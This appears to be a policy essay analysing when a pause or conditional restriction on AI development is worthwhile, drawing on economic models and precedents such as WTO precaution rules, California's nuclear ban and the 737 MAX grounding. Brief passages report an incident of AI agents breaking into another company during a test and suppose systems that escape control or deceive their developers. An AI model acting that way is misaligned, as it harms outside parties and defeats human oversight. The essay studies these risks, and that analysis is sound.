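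Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period at full scale and, if harmful, damage of 4. A regulator who expects to learn nothing should allow it only if the probability of harm is below 25%. Learning from use changes this threshold. The following figures use Gans's payoffs and count both periods equally.

| Probability that AI is harmful | First-period use with no learning | With learning, if the regulator can withdraw AI later | With learning, if the regulator cannot withdraw it |
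|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | Full | 67% |
| 28% | None | Full | 43% |
| 35% | None | Full | None |

If there is a 35% chance that AI is unsafe, using it in the first period has an expected loss of 0.4, but there is a 65% chance that it proves safe and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period. The regulator should therefore allow full use to gather evidence, provided it can withdraw AI if the evidence is bad. If it cannot, an optimistic regulator should slow down, while a mildly pessimistic one should still allow some use.

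Gans also considers "lab learning", where researchers find harms without any public use. A regulator then has no reason to speed up adoption in order to learn. An optimistic regulator that cannot reverse adoption should delay it.

The case for learning from use assumes that society will survive the harms it learns from and can respond to them. This is reasonable for the harms Gans mainly has in mind, such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. It is a poor assumption for a catastrophe that gives no warning, because people would learn of the danger too late to prevent it. The argument applies to catastrophic risk only if smaller failures reveal the danger first.

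Fisher and Hanemann drew the same distinction for natural resources in 1985. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field contains enough oil, and this strengthens the case for some development. But biologists can study the medicinal uses of wild plants without anyone building on the land. Fisher and Hanemann thought that environmental decisions more often resemble the plant example than the oil example. They also stressed that the amount of development matters, since a company may need only a few wells to find out about the field.

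*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a venture investor's model of how firms adopt AI, similarly implies that a limited trial is better than waiting when the skills it builds are worth more than the trial costs. In the model, faster progress in AI can strengthen the case for a trial while weakening the case for full deployment. However, the model covers only commercial risks, and keeping a trial small might not limit the damage from a catastrophically dangerous system.

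The running example can include both kinds of learning. Let g be the chance that a year of going ahead brings decisive evidence. That evidence is useful only if the ban is still available, which has probability 1 − c. The pause then has a threshold of

p* = 5 / {600 × [s − g × (1 − c)]}

Suppose the pause has a 20% chance of bringing decisive evidence, and going ahead has a 50% chance of making the ban impossible. If going ahead is also 20% likely to bring the evidence, p*, the lowest probability of danger that justifies the pause, is 8.3%. If it is 30% likely to, p* is 16.7%. At 40%, the greater chance of getting evidence by going ahead offsets the risk of losing the ban, and no probability of danger below 25% justifies pausing in order to learn. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is could therefore disagree about pausing because one expects to learn mainly from research on existing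 systems and the other from building new ones.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

A regulator may not know which kind of learning matters more, and companies may know things about their technology that the regulator does not. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) looked for rules that work tolerably well whatever a company learns. In their model, the company develops a technology that it cannot later undo, learns privately along the way, and decides when to stop. It prefers more development than society does, perhaps because other people would bear some of the harm.

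The main danger in their model is what they call weak optimism, where the company becomes just confident enough to continue when society, with the same evidence, would want it to stop. This can easily happen with rare disasters, since every stretch without one is mildly reassuring. A tax that rises steadily with the amount of development does not solve the problem, and in the worst case society's losses have no limit. A fixed fee combined with a hard limit on development gives the best guarantee, because the company faces no further charge below the limit that would distort its response to bad news, and it cannot go past the limit however optimistic it is.

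Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, extended this work to a setting where people learn both by scaling up the technology and by letting time pass. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, under which a regulator caps how far a company may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as it learns more. For instance, the regulator might let labs double the computing power they use for training this year, then set next year's limit after seeing how the new systems behave. If the evidence is alarming, the regulator leaves the cap where it is, which amounts to a pause for labs already at the cap.

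To set the limit, the regulator works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only its own information. No rule can guarantee a better result than that path, because the company might know no more than the regulator. A cap along the path guarantees at least this result. A company that goes up to the cap follows the regulator's path. If it holds back, it must have bad news or see value in waiting, and since it is more willing to take risks than society is, society gains from its restraint too.

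Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, with a finite number of technology levels, the adaptive limit is the only time-consistent rule among those with the best worst-case guarantee. Time-consistency means the regulator never reaches a point where a different rule would be better whatever the company knows or wants. Other rules fail because a company may change its behaviour to influence future regulation, the regulator may learn that the threat it was guarding against is impossible, or the regulator may no longer have a reason to carry out an earlier plan once the technology has advanced. The adaptive limit avoids these problems because each period's cap is the one the regulator would choose at that point.

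By the same reasoning, a promise to end a pause on a fixed date regardless of the evidence would not be time-consistent, because the regulator would want to break it if the evidence then pointed to danger. A promise to continue the pause despite strong evidence of safety would have the same flaw.

These results assume that the regulator acts in society's interest, can measure how far the technology has advanced and can enforce the cap. The model has one company and no foreign rival. Real officials might keep a cap low because they fear blame, or raise it under pressure from industry, and time-consistency does not prevent either. The regulator also needs its own estimate of the probability of harm to choose the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo noted in 2024 that the 25th and 75th percentile forecasts of extreme AI risks in one survey differed by a factor of about 100.

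### The 2023 pause in hindsight

Koh and Sanguanmoo apply their argument to *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the 2023 open letter, and conclude that its call for a pause now "seems premature". They reason that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm, and that building them has taught people a great deal about AI's benefits and dangers. They wrote in early June 2026, before a serious but far from catastrophic failure that July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

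Even without that incident, the lack of significant harm would be weak evidence that the letter was wrong. Someone who put the probability of danger at 10% in 2023 already thought there was a 90% chance that things would go well. With the numbers Acemoglu and Lensman use, three years without a disaster lower the probability of one only from 20% to about 18%. Those years are even weaker evidence if the danger comes mainly from systems more capable than any that existed then.

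The lessons from building stronger systems matter more, but a six-month pause would only have delayed most of them by about six months. Anyone who calls the pause premature has to compare the harm from that delay with what researchers and governments could have done with the time, which nobody could observe because no lab paused. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's own model, the regulator should choose each limit using the information available at the time, so hindsight is the wrong test of whether a limit was sensible.

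A better argument that the letter came too early is that developing the immediate successors to GPT-4 may have done little to prevent a later ban, in which case waiting in 2023 had little option value. This is plausible for systems that companies kept on their own computers. It is less clear politically, since industries and governments that come to depend on AI may be harder to persuade. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that warranted policy action might never come. The remark is therefore a reasonable judgment about 2023, but their evidence does not establish it.

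### What researchers can learn without stronger systems

The value of s depends on what people need to find out. Some research doesn't require more capable models, so it can continue while training them is halted. Researchers can study how existing systems behave, including whether they deceive their users and whether their safeguards withstand attack. Governments can test whether inspectors can detect secret training.

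Some harms appear only when many people use a system. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems innocuous at first but affects behaviour more broadly once it is widely used. In schools, AI might discourage students by making assessment harder, but in time it might also give them new ways to learn. Laboratory tests would probably miss such effects. People could still study them in the systems already in use if training were halted, but not if deployment were halted.

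The hardest facts to learn during a training pause are about systems that do not yet exist. Researchers can test whether a safety method works on today's models, but they can only extrapolate to much more capable ones. Gans writes that laboratory findings carry over when there is "model stability", meaning that the same processes operate in the laboratory and in the real world. Drug trials and building codes rely on this stability. An AI that behaves well because it is too weak to do otherwise might behave differently once it is stronger, and studying the weaker system more closely may not reveal that.

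This also limits how far the economic models apply to the 2023 proposal. Lab learning, as Gans calls it, happens before the public adopts a technology, so it can include building a stronger system and testing it in private. Because a pause on deployment allows that work and a pause on training forbids it, a deployment pause could have a higher s than a training pause of the same length. A deployment pause would also leave people exposed to any danger that arises inside the laboratory.

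Evidence of danger may be easier to get from existing systems than evidence of safety. If a common training method already produces models that deceive their developers, that is a reason to worry about stronger models trained the same way, whereas good behaviour in a weak model is only mildly reassuring. In the running example, a training pause is therefore more useful to people who put the probability of danger below 25%, because only evidence of danger would change their minds. People above 25% need evidence that a ban is unnecessary, and to get it they may have to study systems that the pause prevents anyone from building.

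## Waiting in order to make AI safer

A pause can be worthwhile even if it reveals nothing about how dangerous AI is, because researchers can use the time to make AI safer. If they make no progress, people will face the same danger when development resumes.

What a pause does to the danger depends on where the danger comes from. State hazard is the danger from each month spent with AI of a given capability, since a system that runs for longer has more chances to escape control. Step hazard is the danger from each advance to a more capable system, whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan, who takes the distinction from an earlier book by Bostrom, adds the two over the whole course of development:

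H = sum of (state hazard × months spent at each level of capability) + sum of step hazards

The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), which is close to H when H is small. Slowing down without improving safety increases the first sum and leaves the second unchanged.

Suppose the current system has a state hazard of 0.5% a month and the next advance has a step hazard of 10%. Making the advance immediately gives a 9.5% probability of catastrophe. An idle six-month pause adds six months of state hazard and leaves the advance as dangerous as before, so the probability rises to 12.2%. If researchers use the six months to halve the step hazard, the probability falls to 7.7%.

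In Gan's scenario, a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7% of a lab's computing power lengthens development from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing during the extra time, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. An idle pause at the start still slightly reduces the risk, but only because the lab catches up faster afterwards.

### How long to wait

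Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence if the aim is to maximise the life expectancy of people alive today. In his simplest model, the probability of catastrophe must exceed 97% to justify never launching. This threshold does not apply to a pause, because the model compares only launching now with never launching. The threshold would be 33% if success extended remaining life expectancy to 60 years instead of 1,400.

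His next model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let p be the probability that everyone dies if the launch happens today, and k the rate at which safety work lowers that probability. People die at a rate m of 2.5% a year before the launch, which corresponds to 40 remaining years, and at a rate n of 0.07% after a successful one. The best time to wait, in years, is

t = (1/k) × ln[p × (m + k) / (m − n)]

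If the formula gives zero or less, launching at once is best. The same condition gives a justifying probability for waiting at all:

p* = (m − n) / (m + k)

People should wait while the risk is above p* and launch when it has fallen to p*. The formulas give these results:

| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | p* for waiting | Best wait if the risk today is 20% | If it is 50% | If it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
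| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety research makes no progress, k is zero and p* rises to 97%, the same as the threshold for never launching. Waiting is then worthwhile only for someone who would rather never launch.

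The longest waits are justified when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If research is very slow, people die during the wait and the launch is hardly any safer. If it is very fast, it removes most of the danger within a year or two.

Bostrom then adds other features to the model. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, discounting future years of life by 3% a year raises the best wait from 8.8 years to about 15, because the centuries after a successful launch count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best wait falls to about 6 years. The wait lengthens again if people are averse to gambling with their remaining lifespan.

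The model overstates how many people alive today would die during a short delay because it uses a constant 2.5% yearly death rate. Only about 0.75% of them will die in the next year, and that rate will rise as they age. With a current death rate of 0.75% and safety work that reduces the risk by 10% a year, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify starting to wait (p*) falls from 19% to 6%.

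### A short pause after the system exists

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, and safety research may progress at different rates before and after the capability exists. Bostrom calls the earlier period Phase 1. During Phase 1, researchers have to work on weaker systems and on theory without knowing how the final system will be built, and he expects them to make moderate progress.

Phase 2 starts when developers have a system they could deploy. Researchers can then test it, alter it and use it in their work. Bostrom expects safety progress to be very rapid for weeks or months (Phase 2a), then fast for about a year (2b). As the easier problems run out, he expects progress to slow to roughly its Phase 1 rate for several years (2c) and then to become very slow (2d).

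The table above shows why this favours a short pause late in development. If the system has a 20% risk, waiting is worthwhile while researchers are halving the risk each year, since p* is then 3.4%. Once they are cutting it by only 5% a year, p* rises to 32%, and further delay loses more life expectancy than it saves. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years.

When Bostrom also lets the decision-maker choose the length of Phase 1, the best policy is often to hurry through it, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For example, if the capability would normally arrive in five years, the best launch date can be as early as 1.3 years from now, even for someone who wants a pause before deployment.

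The best length for a pause also depends on how dangerous the world is during it. If systems just short of superintelligence make bioweapons or war more likely, the pause should be shorter. A medical breakthrough that greatly slowed ageing would justify a longer pause, because fewer people would die during it.

In Bostrom's last model, the developers do not know how risky their system is. At first, they consider seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely, so the average risk is 50%. They run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by a further fifth. The probability that the system fails a test equals its risk at that time.

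By the time of the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers it to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. The best policy is therefore to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing. A fixed launch date would prevent this. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

### Whether only existing people count

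The most disputed feature of these models is that they count only people who are already alive, and only the length and quality of their lives. Philosophers call views that count only existing people "person-affecting". If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is after 8.8 years, when there is still a 32% chance that everyone dies. If people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect future generations, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk would fall to 16%.

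Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the other threats to humanity's survival that it could help defend against. As Bostrom summarises the result, it is best to launch when another year of safety work would improve the chance of success by the same proportion as the yearly risk from those threats. With an invented yearly risk of 0.1%, the wait in the same example would be about 64 years. A higher yearly risk would shorten the wait, and Binder was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few percent could therefore be a rational gamble for humanity.

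Critics also object to how the models count deaths. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 97% of people, if survivors live for 1,400 years either way. Hardly anyone would agree to the second, and the first is arguably worse because it would probably end humanity. Other critics point out that existing people want their children to have a future and do not want the world to end, regardless of their own life expectancy.

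Bostrom cautions that his analysis omits factors that would affect which launch date is best overall. He replies to the critics that the 97% figure shows only which launches would raise life expectancy under his assumptions, not that such a risk is acceptable. He thinks the person-affecting view may be part of a more plausible ethical view, but does not endorse it as the whole of ethics. He also argues that governments give far more weight to their present citizens than to people who might live in the distant future. Concern for family could favor either a later or an earlier launch, since some old people would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and some young people would want an earlier launch for their parents' sake.

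This is a reasonable defence of studying the question, but it limits how the answer can be used. Anyone who gives even modest weight to future generations should usually favour a longer wait than Bostrom's models recommend. Giving priority to the old, the sick and the poor may justify a shorter wait, because these groups have less to lose from an early launch and are less able to wait.

### How a pause can do harm

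Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying AI's benefits. If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when a pause would do more good. Badly drafted rules may create paperwork without reducing the danger. Development may also move to less careful countries, or into military programmes if a ban exempts national security. These problems raise the probability of catastrophe needed to justify a pause, because they reduce the share of the risk it removes, make it more harmful, or both.

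For this reason he prefers that a leading developer use its head start to pause. This needs no new regulator, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up, but such leads currently last only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, though it is more likely to outlast its purpose, especially if it results from a campaign against AI in general. An international ban would prevent other countries from overtaking those that pause, but if it became permanent, development could not continue anywhere.

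### Four ways to slow a leading lab

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) describes four rules that the US government could impose on leading AI companies.

| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | They can prepare training data for later, and their staff can still find more efficient methods |
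| Minimum shares of computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Publishing everything may make the safety research less relevant to the most advanced systems |
| Delay on the models used for AI research | Companies may use only models trained at least nine months earlier | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Each company may cause at most a 1% existential risk per month | Assessors have to put a number on the risk while companies press for a low one |

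The AI Futures Project recommends starting with the simplest option, then using either the second or the third while moving towards the risk ceiling. Safety research must be public because outsiders can rarely tell it apart from research into more capable AI. A company that tried to use its safety allowance to get ahead would have to share the results with its competitors.

A risk ceiling of 1% a month is very high. If three companies each operated at that level for 18 months, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe would be about 42%. The AI Futures Project compares the ceiling with US aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. In its worked example, the risk is 75% if development continues at full speed and around 40% under this kind of regulation.

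These rules would bind only American companies, so the time they gain depends on how quickly a rival catches up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. An international agreement could last years or decades.

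### A risk ceiling with a limit on delay

Gan tests whether a government can both cap risk and limit how far its companies fall behind schedule. The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months. A company can be at most 12 months late at each milestone, so it has 30 months in total. The cap on risk is a hazard of 4.92% a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each.

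Without any safety research, the final system would have a state hazard about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve the hazard 5.8 times. If the lab devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take about 2.9 months, and all of them at least 17.2 months. That fits into the 30 months available, but only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. Below that level, no rule can meet both the hazard ceiling and the 30-month limit.

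This is a minimum, because a lab that spent everything on safety would never build the final system. Gan therefore proposes a policy called learn-then-replay:

1. For 12 months the lab stops improving its AI and spends all its computing power on safety research.
2. It then resumes development along its original path. Because its computing power has grown, it needs only an eighth of the total to match its old pace.
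3. It spends the other seven eighths on safety research during the 18 months of development.
4. It reaches every milestone exactly 12 months late, which uses up the permitted delay but does not exceed it.

This policy works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. This threshold is higher than the 57% minimum because the lab spends some computing power on development and because the policy has to protect people from step hazard as well as state hazard. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results do not show whether any policy would work.

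At the 69% level, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the original scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Most of this loss comes early, because they receive no services for the first 30 months. The 2% risk mentioned earlier for the same policy applies if research is as productive as Gan assumes.

The low figures depend on the whole policy, since the ceiling alone would allow a probability of catastrophe as high as 77% over 30 months. A strict ceiling can also cause long delays. The version Gan simulates takes 25 months longer than full speed if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months longer if it is a quarter as productive.

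The 18 months, the 75% risk and the 12-month limit are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements, and Gan chose other values for illustration. Gan's working paper assumes that the lab obeys the rules and that assessors can measure the hazard. A full-speed risk of 25%, 10% or 5% would require the same productivity if the ceiling were lowered in proportion.

Gan also runs ten versions of the model with different assumptions about how safety research works. Minimum shares of computing power lower the probability of catastrophe in all ten, by 15 to 71 percentage points. A pause that moves computing power into safety research lowers it by 21 to 68 points. The effect of the risk ceiling ranges from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise, and the effect of delaying the models used in research ranges from a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise. The AI Futures Project's preferred rule is therefore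 among the less reliable in these tests, although the project's version would adjust to the danger in ways that Gan's does not.

### Early or late

Bostrom recommends pausing late, while learn-then-replay begins with the pause. The two models make different assumptions about how dangerous a system is after developers have built it but before they release it. In Bostrom's main models, AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so the only harm from keeping a finished system in the laboratory is the ordinary deaths that occur in the meantime. In Gan's model, the lab keeps running its current system during a pause, and state hazard continues.

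Gan calculates the value of another month of pause as

(share of later hazard that a month of research removes × hazard still to come) − state hazard of the current system

At the start, the current system is weak and almost all the danger lies ahead, so a month of waiting is worth a lot. Three quarters of the danger arises in the last three of the 18 months. By then the current system is so dangerous that waiting does more harm than good. If the lab keeps its usual share of safety research, a pause stops being worthwhile after month 15.9.

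This result assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its findings apply fully to stronger systems. If research becomes three times as productive by the end, an immediate pause is still best. If half of what researchers learn also stops being useful along the way, the best 12-month pause starts in month 9.2. That pause reduces the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause. Choosing the wrong date therefore matters much less than not pausing.

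The AI Futures Project also thinks that slowing down is most valuable late, when stronger AI can help with safety research and haste is more dangerous. But it warns against simply planning to pause later, because the government may change its mind, or companies may pass a dangerous milestone before officials agree they have reached it. Its members are confident that aggressive slowing should begin around the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which they expect between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether it should begin now, though all would start with modest trials.

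The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, which is a reason to doubt that unreleased systems are harmless. A late pause therefore has to restrict how developers run their systems internally as well as when they release them.

### How productive safety research has to be

In both models, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify waiting depends on how much safety research reduces the danger. Gan writes that nobody has measured this. The scenario assumes that each month of research at its usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. That figure is derived from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, so it cannot be evidence for that judgment.

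In the running example, a one-year pause costs 5 and a catastrophe costs 1,000. Suppose the lab moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety work for the year, as in one of Gan's pauses. The example leaves out any danger during the pause.

| Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's value | Share of risk removed | p* |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 67% | 0.7% |
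| 10% | 20% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 23% |

Halving the productivity of safety research hardly changes p*, because the first few months of research remove much of the risk. Even if productivity is a tenth of Gan's value, the pause is justified if the probability of catastrophe is above 2.5%. The case for the pause is weak only if safety research achieves almost nothing. People who disagree about whether the research is good or just adequate may therefore still agree about the pause.

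The evidence that research achieves more than that is mostly indirect. Gan cites a September 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argues that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones. Gan calls this a reason for optimism, but not a number a regulator can rely on. A useful measurement would have to show how much a method reduces the danger of current systems and how much of that protection carries over to stronger ones, which is harder to show.

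A government can judge whether a pause is worthwhile using the average productivity it expects from safety research, but to guarantee a ceiling and a deadline it needs to know the lowest productivity it might face. If it thinks safety research is equally likely to be as productive as Gan assumes or only 1% as productive, the pause removes 46% of the risk on average, and p* is 1.1%. That average is too optimistic if safety research is least productive when AI is most dangerous, which is quite likely because AI that is hard to make safe would be more dangerous for that reason.

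## Restrictions that last until specified evidence arrives

Nobody knows how quickly safety research will reduce the danger from AI, so any end date for a pause is a guess. A conditional restriction needs no end date, but its designers must decide what the evidence has to show (the lift condition), who judges it, who has to produce it, and what happens if it never arrives. If they leave these questions open, the restriction can last far longer than its supporters intended.

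### Provisional precaution in trade and European law

International trade law has rules for restrictions of this kind. A government that keeps out foreign food or plants on health grounds normally needs scientific evidence of a risk. Under Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on sanitary measures, a government without enough evidence may still act provisionally. In *Japan – Agricultural Products* (1999), the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, set out four requirements:

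1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases its measure on the information available.
3. It seeks the further information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

A government that fails any one of them loses the exception.

The dispute concerned the codling moth, a fruit pest. Japan made exporters test their quarantine treatment separately on each variety of fruit, and it defended the rule as provisional. The Appellate Body found that the information Japan had collected did not address the main question of whether the treatment works less well on some varieties than on others. It also found that Japan had taken too long to review the rule, although the duty to do so had existed only since January 1995. How long a review may reasonably take depends partly on how hard the evidence is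 to get, and in this case it was fairly easy. One scientific adviser thought that the American alternative, a single treatment for all varieties, had no scientific basis either. Japan lost the exception because it had not done the research, whether or not its fears were justified.

Under these rules, the government that imposes a restriction has to look for the evidence that might end it, though another country must first complain and make an initial case against the measure. Lang (2008) pointed out a further problem that arises when a government acts provisionally and then neglects the research or the review. If it had to drop the measure, the public would lose protection from a danger that might be real because officials had failed to study it.

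In later cases the Appellate Body explained that evidence is insufficient when it does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk. Evidence that was once sufficient can become insufficient if new findings cast doubt on it. A government can therefore have grounds to restore a restriction even if it was right to lift it.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) applies similar ideas to health and the environment. The Commission says officials should keep a precautionary measure while the science is incomplete or inconclusive and they still consider the risk too high to impose on society. They may therefore lift it before the science is complete if they decide that the remaining risk is acceptable, which the Commission regards as a political judgment. A measure is provisional because knowledge may develop, but it needs no time limit.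 Officials should not use tight budgets or political priorities to excuse long delays in research or review.

The Commission also considers who must produce the evidence. Companies that sell medicines, pesticides or food additives must show that their products are safe before they can sell them. For most other products, consumers and their associations must show that they are dangerous, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official EU summary. Officials can shift the burden to the producer in a particular case, but the Commission refuses to make this a general rule.

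### How the burden of proof sets the duration

Suppose researchers study an AI technology every year. Whether it is safe or dangerous, they have a 10% chance each year of proving which it is. Otherwise the results are inconclusive.

If developers must prove safety, a restriction on safe AI lasts ten years on average, and dangerous AI stays restricted permanently. If officials must prove danger within a year to keep the restriction, it ends after one year for safe AI, but also for 90% of dangerous AI. The research is the same in both cases. Its results are usually inconclusive, and the burden of proof determines whether the restriction then stays in place.

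In the running example, a permanent ban costs 200 and brings a net benefit of 600 if AI is dangerous. Suppose that each year of restriction costs 5, that developers must prove safety, and that dangerous AI never passes the test. Then

p* = (cost of restricting safe AI) / (600 + cost of restricting safe AI)

| Yearly chance that safe AI meets the condition | Average wait if AI is safe | p* |
|---|---|---|
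| 50% | 2 years | 1.6% |
| 25% | 4 years | 3.2% |
| 10% | 10 years | 7.7% |
| 0% | It never ends | 25% |

If safe AI can never meet the condition, the restriction is in effect a permanent ban and has the same p*. Someone who puts the probability of danger at 5% should support the restriction only if safe AI would have at least a 16% chance of meeting the condition each year.

Dangerous systems sometimes pass real tests, and repeated attempts make this more likely. If dangerous AI has a 2% chance of passing each year, the chance that it has passed at least once is 18% after ten years and 45% after thirty. Whoever judges the results should therefore weigh earlier failures along with the latest pass, or require new kinds of evidence at each attempt.

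A judge who demands too much evidence makes the opposite mistake. When another year has a 20% chance of bringing decisive evidence, pausing to learn is justified only while the probability of catastrophe is above 4.2%, so the restriction should be lifted once the probability falls below that threshold. If lifting the restriction requires certainty, it can stay in force after further research has stopped being worth the delay.

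### California's nuclear ban

California has had a conditional ban on new nuclear power plants since 1976. Under the provision reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2*, the state energy commission must first find that a demonstrated technology for disposing of high-level nuclear waste exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The commission then reports to the legislature, which can reject the finding. The ban exempted four reactors at the Diablo Canyon and San Onofre plants.

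This condition is fairly specific, and a named body decides whether it has been met, but in 50 years it never has been. According to *AB 2647* (2026), the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' analysis of a nuclear power bill, neither the commission nor the federal nuclear regulator has ever found that a demonstrated disposal technology exists. The US government was supposed to start accepting spent fuel by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for the site, but technical and legal challenges, poor management and rising costs delayed the programme. A company that wants to build a reactor in California can do little about these problems, and the federal government doesn't lose much if the reactor is never built.

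The utility PG&E challenged the ban and lost in the Supreme Court in 1983. Only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, but states may make economic decisions about power plants. The court accepted the ban as an economic decision because the lack of a permanent disposal site could have unknown costs. California could therefore justify the ban by showing that disposal costs were uncertain, without showing that they would be high.

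Opponents of the ban have tried to change the law instead of meeting the condition. The Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026), which supports the ban, counts half a dozen failed attempts in twenty years. One bill to amend the ban failed in February 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB305*. Another would have exempted reactors with a federally licensed design, but legislators reduced it to a study of nuclear power in April, according to Davis Vanguard's *Environmental Groups Celebrate Defeat of AB 2647* (2026). Opponents have had more success in other states. Wisconsin repealed a similar ban in 2016 and West Virginia did so in 2022, although the country still had no permanent repository for spent fuel.

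The ban may also have made it harder to measure what California loses by keeping it. Lisa Calderon, who wrote the bill, complained that the ban led state agencies to leave nuclear power out of their 2021 models of a carbon-free grid. The loss may be small. In Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026), Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate the original agreement to close Diablo Canyon, says no power company in the state has had any interest in building more plants. But this is weak evidence about what companies would do without the ban, because they have little reason to plan plants they are not allowed to build.

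### When the restricted company can supply the evidence

Boeing was in a much better position than California's utilities when regulators around the world grounded its 737 MAX in March 2019. Two crashes had killed 346 people, and investigators had traced them to software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required new software, procedures and pilot training, and let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after 20 months. Boeing could do most of the work itself, and was losing billions of dollars while the aircraft stayed on the ground.

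How long a 737 MAX grounding lasted depended on the regulator as well as the evidence. European regulators approved the aircraft in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. The length also depended on how narrow the fault was. When a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft and approved an inspection procedure less than three weeks later.

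The MAX is also an example of too little caution. Regulators let it keep flying after the first crash, in October 2018, and a second crash killed 157 people.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a drug trial from starting or continuing by ordering a clinical hold. The agency has to tell the company what is wrong, and the company may have to run another animal study, for instance, or lower the dose. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to reply. The company therefore knows what evidence to produce and when it will get an answer.

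The agency can still decide the answer is inadequate, and some companies abandon the drug because the extra work costs too much. An average duration that covers only lifted holds can therefore mislead, because it leaves out holds that never end.

### A condition that officials can meet themselves

The US pause on funding for gain-of-function research had a looser condition for ending. In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause was to last until the government had consulted experts and adopted a new policy. It ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing proposed experiments.

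Nobody had shown by then that the experiments were safe. Officials could still end the pause because the condition for ending it was their own decision, and the new procedure let them judge each experiment separately.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of dangerous gain-of-function research, again until a new policy was ready, and gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the existing rules. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. Officials who control the condition for lifting a restriction can end it quickly if doing so is a priority for them, but they can also let it continue.

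### Which conditions people manage to meet

| Restriction | Who can do what the condition requires | Who judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's nuclear ban | The federal government | The state energy commission | In force since 1976 |
| Gain-of-function pause of 2014 | Federal officials | Federal officials | Ended after 38 months |
| Grounding of the 737 MAX | Boeing | National aviation regulators | Ended after 20 months in the United States |
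| FDA clinical hold | The drug company | The FDA | Ends if the FDA accepts the company's answer |

A restriction tends to end when its condition is testable and a named judge decides whether it has been met, because the people affected know what to do and whom to convince. The judge also finds it harder to ask for something new each time. California's ban has both features but has not ended, and there is no one who both wants to lift it and can produce the required evidence. The 2014 pause, by contrast, ended even though its condition was vague.

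These cases are too few to support a general rule, and they differ in other ways. Engineers could find and repair the fault in the 737 MAX, but spent nuclear fuel stays hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years, so it would be hard to show that a disposal method works even if utilities were in charge of disposal.

Like Boeing, AI companies have the money, staff and motive to meet a condition for lifting a restriction. But if the condition requires knowledge that nobody can yet produce, they are in the same position as the Californian utilities.

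### What would end the proposed halts on AI

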